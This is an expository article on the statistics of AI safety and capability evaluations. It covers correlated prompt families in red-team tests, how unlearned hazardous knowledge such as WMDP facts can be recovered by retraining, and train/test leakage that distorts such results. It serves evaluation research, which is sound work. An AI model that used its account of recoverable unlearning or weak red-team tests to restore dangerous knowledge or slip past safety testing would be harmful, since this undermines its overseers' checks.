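Many safety tests used to find prompts that produce harmful responses consist of prompt families, in which one template or request yields many prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the design effect to these tests. When families are large, even a weak correlation within them can make the effective sample much smaller. With ρ = 0.1, families of ten have a design effect of 1.9, and families of 25 have one of 3.4, which reduces the effective sample to 29% of the apparent one.

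Correlated prompts make it easier for an unsafe model to pass a test with no failures. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, and a model gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts like these. If the prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful responses is 0.5%. If they form 52 families of ten, and the model responds in the same way to every prompt in a family, the chance is 0.99⁵² = 59%.

For intermediate cases, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate of harmful responses vary from family to family. With ρ = 0.1, one such model gives 2.6%, while putting the effective sample size of 274 into the formula for independent prompts gives 6.4%. This shortcut can therefore be quite inaccurate when failures are rare.

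The estimated rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's disclosure that, on 4 of 328 prompts, evaluators judged a Claude 2 response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were judged more harmful than a refusal. If one such response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses.

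Kaur argues that a claim about deployment is about responses, because users receive responses, and that the disclosure gives only the rate for prompts. Readers also cannot treat the 1,640 responses as independent. In one of the four cases, the prompt affected about half of the sampled responses, far more than the overall rate suggests.

When a human tester adapts each prompt to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial must start over with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur asks developers to report the number of trials and failures in the same unit, along with the number of responses per prompt and an estimate of ρ. None of the nine public disclosures Kaur reviewed gave enough information about dependence to interpret its results.

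### Detecting dependence from results alone

To calculate a design effect, a tester has to know which items belong together. Yen's Q3, a statistic from research on exams, can detect dependent items without that information, but it requires results from many language models. The tester first fits a statistical model that gives each language model an ability and each item a difficulty, and uses it to predict the probability that each language model answers each item correctly. The residual is the actual result, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, minus that probability. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the language models.

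Suppose a model has a predicted 60% chance of getting each of two items right. If it gets both right, both residuals are 0.4, and if it gets both wrong, both are −0.6. When, across many models, both items are right or both are wrong more often than the models' abilities predict, Q3 is positive, and the two items have something in common besides general ability.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated Q3 for five benchmarks from the results of several thousand models. They took a Q3 above 0.20, after adjusting for the average, as a sign that a pair of items was dependent. The last column is the share of such pairs multiplied by the number of other items in the benchmark.

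| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Average dependent partners per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 56 |
| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 8 |
| ARC (school science) | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 13 |

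Li and colleagues conclude that independence holds reasonably well, apart from a few pairs that probably share a template or topic. Still, 1% of pairs is a lot in a large benchmark, though some of the links may come from mistakes that related language models share, not from the items. These benchmarks do have little dependence compared with DiagnosticIQ, so the problem varies from test to test. It can vary even between tests made from the same questions. GSM-Symbolic takes its templates from GSM8K but turns each into many variants, and those variants had a ρ of 0.74.

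Low Q3 values don't show that a benchmark is safe to split into T and V. If one skill is enough to answer every item, the statistical model treats that skill as ability and removes it before calculating Q3. The residuals could then be uncorrelated even though training on half the items would teach a model to answer the rest. Twins with opposite answers could have a strongly negative Q3, which a search for values above 0.20 would miss.

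A high ρ is equally weak evidence of leakage, because items can be similar in difficulty without sharing any information. When Qiu accounted for task difficulty in SWE-bench Verified, the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012. In MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu grouped items by subject and level and found a ρ of 0.40, although nothing indicates that the problems in a group come from the same source. The uneven accuracy across rules in DiagnosticIQ is ambiguous for the same reason. De Silva and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models recognize the form of a rule instead of evaluating its conditions, but their baseline assumes that all rules are equally difficult, so the unevenness may simply reflect that some rules are harder than others.

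### Deleting related items or keeping them

Deleting related items makes the ordinary standard error valid again, but it also leaves fewer items. For the 785 questions of WMDP-Deduped, in parts of 157, Deeb and Roger calculate that the uncertainty over two runs is at most

1.96 × √(1 ÷ (4 × 2 × 157)) = 0.055

or 5.5 points in either direction. This is the half-width of a 95% interval at an accuracy of 50%, where it is widest. At 79% it is 4.5 points. Neither figure includes the effect of reporting the best of many measurements.

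Small differences between unlearning methods are therefore hard to detect. If two methods both leave accuracy near 79%, comparing only their averages leaves an uncertainty of about 6.4 points in the difference. Miller recommends comparing the results item by item, which reduces the uncertainty to about 4.3 points if exactly one of the two unlearned models is right on 15% of the items.

Keeping the related items would often give a more precise score. One item from each of k clusters gives an effective sample size of k. Keeping all m items in each cluster gives km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which is larger unless ρ is 1. If WMDP's 3,260 questions formed clusters of four with ρ = 0.5, keeping them all, with each cluster entirely on one side of the split, would reduce the uncertainty over two runs from 5.5 to 4.3 points. The filtered set of 785 would be more precise only if the full set's design effect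 exceeded 3,260 ÷ 785, or about 4.2.

Keeping related items and clustering the standard errors is therefore better when a test involves no retraining, or when the set is too small to lose items. But this works only if the tester can identify the clusters and has enough of them. Qiu tried estimating the error by resampling whole clusters from the test itself. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project, because the variation between clusters can't be estimated from a single cluster.

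Anglin adjusts for a small number of clusters by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 12.7 for two. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts from each, this raised the coverage of one kind of interval from 93.0% to 94.7%. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the most clustered samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the ordinary interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, even if the items are independent. A single part, with 157 items, is that small.

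These corrections change the width of the interval but not its centre, so they cannot correct for leakage from T to V. Suppose unlearning has removed every fact, but the model can learn the answers to 40% of the items in V from T. It gets those right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%. With 157 items, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 47% to 63%. A design effect of 3 widens it to between 42% and 68%, which still excludes the 25% that the model would score without leakage. Adding more items of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value.

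The tester has to prevent this kind of leakage when dividing the items. Keeping each cluster in one group works only if the clusters are broad enough. Qiu found this when dividing the GSM-Symbolic templates into one group for estimating ρ and another for checking the predictions. Qiu first split the templates separately at each difficulty level, so between 28 and 37 original questions had easier and harder versions in different groups. Qiu had to redo the analysis with all versions of each question in the same group.

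## How leakage raises or lowers the reported result

Leakage from T to V usually raises accuracy on V. This makes the model look better than it is in a capability test, but it makes the method look worse than it is in an unlearning test, where a high score on V counts against the method. Leaks that involve the retain set can also distort measurements of how much unlearning damages other knowledge.

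| What the tester measures | Where the leak is | Error in the score | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model could do before training on T | From T to V | Too high | The model already had the ability |
| What a model could do before training on T | Between twins with opposite answers, one in T and one in V | Too low, if the model repeats the memorized answer | The model lacked the ability |
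| Whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses new ones | From training requests to reworded test requests | Too many refusals | The model refuses new requests reliably |
| Whether unlearning removed facts | From T to V | Too high | Unlearning only hid the facts |
| Whether unlearning removed facts | From retain items used in unlearning to V | Too high | The method cannot remove the facts |
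| How much other knowledge survived unlearning | From the forget set to the retain items in the test | Too low | Unlearning destroyed unrelated knowledge |
| How much other knowledge survived unlearning | The same retain items in training and in the test | Too high | Unlearning did no damage |

### Gains on test questions that the model never saw

Researchers first studied this problem in ordinary capability tests. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues examined open-domain question answering, where a system answers general-knowledge questions without a passage to read from. They found that many test questions were rewordings of training questions, and that systems did much worse on the others. The overall score therefore overstated how well the systems would handle new questions.

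That comparison can't fully separate the effect of overlap from the difficulty of the questions, but an experiment can if it trains one model on the related items and compares its scores before and after. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with exact copies and with semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in a changed form. Training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR story puzzles raised its accuracy on both halves by about 20 points, as did training on exact copies. Training it on the texts from its own training data with the highest cosine similarity to MuSR items barely changed its accuracy. High similarity between training text and test items is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated.

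On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, training on semantic duplicates of one half raised accuracy on the other half by 7.2 points, while training on exact copies raised it by 2.4 points. If each half has about 210 tasks, the standard error of a single score is 3.4 points, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. Training on the semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of Python tasks, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had probably become better at short Python tasks in general. The 7.2-point gain is a real improvement if the tester wants to know how well the trained model writes short programs, but the higher score overstates what the model could do before the training.

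Training on related items can also lower a score. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of one half raised accuracy on the other half by 6.5 points, while training on semantic duplicates barely helped. One type of semantic duplicate, made by combining shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on both halves by 8.5 to 8.9 points. Accuracy on a set of science questions stayed flat, so the training had not damaged the model generally. A tester who saw only the score after training would have underestimated the model.

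Some testers look for inflated scores by rewording the test and checking whether accuracy falls. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer the original question correctly and fail a paraphrase, but that in many other cases the reverse happens. Memorized wording can explain only the first pattern, so a fall in accuracy should be interpreted with caution. Suppose 12 of 100 answers change from right to wrong after rewording and 8 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, but the standard error of that fall is √(12 + 8) ≈ 4.5 points, so it may be due to chance. Rewording also does little to expose leakage between items, because a model that learned "Canberra" from T can use it however V is worded.

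### Whether leakage explains the recovery of pretrained facts

In unlearning tests, leakage distorts the results of good methods the most, which makes good and bad methods look more alike. Suppose the original model scores 90% on V after retraining, and a leak in T then reveals the answers to a fifth of V. The original model already answered most of those questions correctly, so its score rises only to 92%. A model that has lost every fact goes from 25% to 40%, and its recovery rate from 28% to 43%. For a method that left most of the facts in place, the leak raises the recovery rate only from 88% to 91%.

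Deeb and Roger found recovery rates at the high end of this scale. In their main experiment, they applied gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers to Llama 3 8B, using Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. Gradient difference and RMU reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts considerably, while random incorrect answers reduced it less. RTT then brought accuracy close to its original level, with recovery rates above 88%.

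They also checked whether the unlearning had been too weak. On Years, they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but accuracy on V after RTT stayed high. RTT often recovered the facts even when unlearning was done without trying to protect other knowledge. It also restored most of the lost accuracy in Zephyr, a different language model to which RMU's developers had applied RMU themselves.

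None of these checks rules out leakage, but leakage alone could explain the results only if it were very large. If the original model scores 90%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 79%. For a model that had lost all the facts to reach that accuracy, a share L of the answers would have to be inferable from T, where L + (1 − L) × 0.25 = 0.79, so L is 72%. If the original model scores only 70%, L is still 49%. In Years, this means that roughly half to three quarters of the held-out dates would have to be inferable from the dates of other events.

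The corrected version of Random Birthdays showed that the RTT procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. But Deeb and Roger had no naive model for the real facts, and the multiple-choice version of TOFU shows that a leak can be large. Later studies that reused Deeb and Roger's questions provide an indirect check.

### Later unlearning methods tested on the same questions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain how retraining on T can restore V without any leakage. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost that fact or because it has lost part of the concept of a capital. They compared the weight changes that unlearning different facts would cause. By this measure, unlearning France's capital also weakened Spain's, 84% as strongly.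 Retraining on other capitals would repair the part that the facts share, so the model could answer "Paris" again without being retrained on that fact.

Their method, CIR, is meant to leave the shared part unchanged. It finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most on the forget set, treats them as common to many texts, and removes them from the calculation before each change to the weights. They tested it on Llama 3.1 with questions from WMDP-Deduped, keeping only those with short answers that the model could answer better than chance, which left 144 questions on biology and 203 on computer security. They used about a fifth of these to develop the method and reported results on the other 112 and 165. They retrained on 80% of those remaining questions and tested on the rest, so each V seems to have had only about 22 biology or 33 security questions.

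Sondej and Yang attribute Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates to the damage they let unlearning do to the model. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining usually reversed the unlearning that happened after the loss on the retain set (a measure of how badly the model predicts that text) had risen by 0.1%, but not the unlearning that happened before. Sondej and Yang say Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% change in this loss, but the limit was actually a 5% fall in accuracy, and the two scales are not interchangeable. Sondej and Yang also chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it needs testing on new runs.

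In one study, CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy 80 times as much as the best earlier method on biology and 30 times as much on computer security. The ratios are large mainly because the earlier methods barely reduced accuracy. If CIR reduced accuracy on biology by about 34 points, as it did in a later study, the best earlier method reduced it by less than half a point.

In that later study, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a step called minor component unlearning (MCU), which makes the unlearning objective ignore the directions in which internal activity varies most. They used the same 203 and 144 questions, along with Years, and put 80% of each set in T. The table gives scores on V after retraining, except in the second column.

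| Set | Original model, not retrained | RMU | CIR | CIR with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years | 68.4% | 64.3% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

Scores after RMU stayed high, broadly as Deeb and Roger had found. Scores after CIR and MCU together were close to the 25% chance level. These models still scored between 63.8% and 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original, so general damage doesn't explain the low scores.

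Xiao and colleagues give no score for the original model after retraining, so the exact recovery rate is unknown. Dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score before retraining gives 55% for computer security, 41% for biology and 45% for Years. A model that only guesses would get 43%, 39% and 37%, so the unlearned model recovered about 20%, 4% and 14% of the above-chance accuracy. These figures are probably slightly too high, because retraining would also have raised the original model's score. For example, after gradient ascent and retraining, a model scored 69.0% on biology, five points above the original.

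Part of such a gain may come from the scoring. Xiao and colleagues report the average probability a model gives to the correct option, not the share of questions it answers correctly. A model that gives every correct option 60% scores 60%, although it would answer every question correctly. Retraining can raise the score by making the model more confident, even if its answers stay the same. The question sets in V are also small, with about 41 questions on computer security and 29 on biology, so the differences between CIR with and without MCU are uncertain.

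The low scores put a rough limit on leakage. If T leaked a share L of the answers in V, even a model that had lost every fact should score about L + (1 − L) × 0.25 after retraining. The scores with CIR and MCU imply that L is about 9% for computer security, 2% for biology and 8% for Years, far below the 49% to 72% needed to explain Deeb and Roger's results. The check is indirect, since unlearning may have made it harder for the model to learn or use the leaked information. It also covers only a filtered part of WMDP-Deduped and none of MMLU. Testing a naive model would still give a better estimate.

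Whether CIR and MCU remove facts or make them slow to recover is less clear. In a simplified model, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change in one direction that retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's internal activity in that direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then when retraining has reversed 99% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% of the change in the second. Reversing 99% of the change in the second would take 100 times as many steps. Unlearning in low-variance directions would then resist retraining even if the information were still in the weights.

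Xiao and colleagues also argue that more steps won't help, because low-variance directions mostly encode details of individual texts, so the effects of different items in T cancel out. They then trained the unlearned models to reproduce the original model's internal activity on T. This restored almost everything after gradient ascent, but with CIR and MCU the scores on V were only 28.7% for computer security and 28.0% for biology. These results make it harder to believe that a little more retraining would bring the facts back, but they don't establish that the weights contain no information about the facts.

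In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested a related method that weakens the common directions instead of removing them. They took 189 biology and 298 computer security questions from WMDP-Deduped and held out half of each, 95 and 149 questions, as V. T contained sentences stating the facts from the other half. They tested three language models on these two sets and three others. After retraining, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the target answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, with a median of 10.

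For Llama 3.1 on biology, the probability of the correct answer was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 during retraining. These figures aren't comparable with the 25% chance level, because the model may still recognize the correct answer. If it gave that answer a probability of 0.033 and each wrong option 0.001, it would choose correctly every time. Interpreting the figures therefore also requires the probabilities of the wrong options.

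Sondej and colleagues tried 30 settings for each method and averaged the ten with the lowest probability after retraining. They acknowledge that this selection makes every method look better than it is. Most of the advantage remained when they reported the median setting instead, so selection doesn't explain it.

Some of the recovery that remains after CIR may come from guessable questions. Sondej and Yang examined 28 computer security questions and found that retraining raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions but in only 14% of the other seven. A gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is weak. But the wording of some questions does reveal the answer. One asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the answer is that it sets a maximum length. Such questions make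 an unlearning method look less effective than it is.

These studies leave Deeb and Roger's conclusion about the methods they tested largely intact. But they show that recovery isn't always high for facts from pretraining, and that a model can perform well on the retain set without the facts being easy to restore.

### Overlap between the forget set and the retain set

A retain score should fall only if unlearning damages knowledge the model was supposed to keep. If a retain item depends on a forgotten fact, the score also falls when unlearning works. Suppose the forget set covers the 1986 Challenger disaster, and a retain item asks what year NASA first grounded its shuttle fleet after an accident. A model that has forgotten the disaster's date, as intended, may no longer be able to answer.

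Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 retain questions correctly, and ten of the 100 depend on forgotten facts. If the original model gets eight of those ten right and the unlearned model gets none, the retain score falls from 80% to 72%. The tester would wrongly report that unlearning had destroyed a tenth of the model's other knowledge. Deleting the ten questions and comparing the models again would reveal the error.

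Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, warn that such overlap can occur when a program uses a graph of facts built by a language model to separate the two sets. They created SUITE, a collection of training and test questions that sorts the retain questions by how close they are to the forgotten topic. It also has separate questions that share only a word or a sentence pattern with the forget set.

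They used it to measure the opposite error, which occurs when a tester scores a model on the retain questions it trained on during unlearning. They made a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster, using a simpler set of questions modelled on an earlier benchmark. The table gives the share of retain questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | Retain questions used in unlearning | Unused questions at the same distance from the topic | Other facts about the shuttle Challenger |
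|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Gradient difference | 44.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| NPO | 76.5% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| JensUn | 26.9% | 36.0% | 0% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 37.6% | 0% |

A tester who scored NPO on the retain questions used in unlearning would report an accuracy gain of almost 49 points. On unused questions about equally distant topics, accuracy fell by about 15 points. Gradient difference gained 17 points on the used questions and lost 22 on the unused ones. Both methods train the model on the correct answers to the retain questions, so it can learn those answers while losing others. JensUn and RMU are designed to keep the model's behaviour on retain text unchanged, and their scores hardly moved on either set.

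The last column shows damage that doesn't appear even in the results for unused questions at a moderate distance. Three of the four methods left the model unable to answer any question about the shuttle itself, such as when it first flew. The percentages suggest that there were only 25 such questions, but a fall from 44% to zero is too large to attribute to chance. Whether this counts as damage depends on the boundary of what the model was meant to forget, since a developer who wanted it to forget everything about the shuttle would call the result a success.

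Unlearning also affected questions that share only a word with the forget set. One asks which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but all four unlearned models in the table failed. A tester who took retain questions only from distant subjects would miss these failures.

SUITE also shows how test questions in the same form as the unlearning questions can make a method look more effective than it is. After RMU, the model gave only 4% of the forgotten facts when asked about them directly. But when Peleg and colleagues reversed the questions, giving the fact and asking for the topic, it answered correctly for all 25 facts. After NPO, the model scored 16% on the direct questions and 92% on the reversed ones. But the reversed questions all have essentially the same answer, because the facts belong to one topic. A model could answer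 all 25 from one surviving association, so they provide much less evidence than 25 unrelated questions would.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can't tell which way a leak moves the result without knowing what the test was for. A report should say whether the test measures what the model knew beforehand, what it can do after training, whether unlearning removed facts, or how much other knowledge survived. It should also describe how the testers filtered and split the items, give the number left after each step, and include examples from T, V and the retain set. "We held out 20%" is not enough, because it doesn't show whether two questions about the same person could end up on different sides of the split.

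The reader needs a naive model's accuracy on V before and after training on T to judge the size of the error. For an unlearning test, the report should also give both accuracies for the original model and the unlearned model. It should give these figures, not only a recovery rate or a claim that one method is 30 times better. It should also state the chance level and the scoring rule, since 60% of answers correct and an average probability of 60% mean different things.

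Even without a naive model, the direction of the error helps in interpreting the score. Leakage from T to V can explain a high score after RTT but not a low one, unless the set contains twins with opposite answers. To interpret a low score, evaluators need to check instead whether the retraining could have recovered hidden facts.

Reports should also list how many settings the testers tried and how they chose among them. Deeb and Roger kept the highest accuracy after retraining, which tends to overstate recovery, while Sondej and colleagues favoured unlearning settings with the lowest probability, which tends to understate it. Testers can avoid both errors by choosing the settings on one group of held-out items and reporting the result on another. Readers can use the number of items in V, and of independent clusters among them, to judge how much of the remaining difference could be chance.

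Retain scores should come from questions the model did not train on during unlearning, with separate scores for topics close to the unlearned material and topics far from it. If most of the questions are about distant topics, a single average can hide a complete loss of the facts closest to that material.

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) recommend checking capability tests for contamination before releasing results. They trained each of four models on 300 questions it had previously answered wrongly, then tried to distinguish these from 300 others. Their most consistent method asks the model to write out the answer options and compares them with the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of contaminated questions found with the share of flags that are right, was between 82% and 88%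 on MMLU. A simpler method, which cuts off the first part of each question, scored between 51% and 69%, while flagging every question would have scored 67%. A report should therefore give the detection method and its error rate, and should cover leakage between items separately, because these methods don't detect it.
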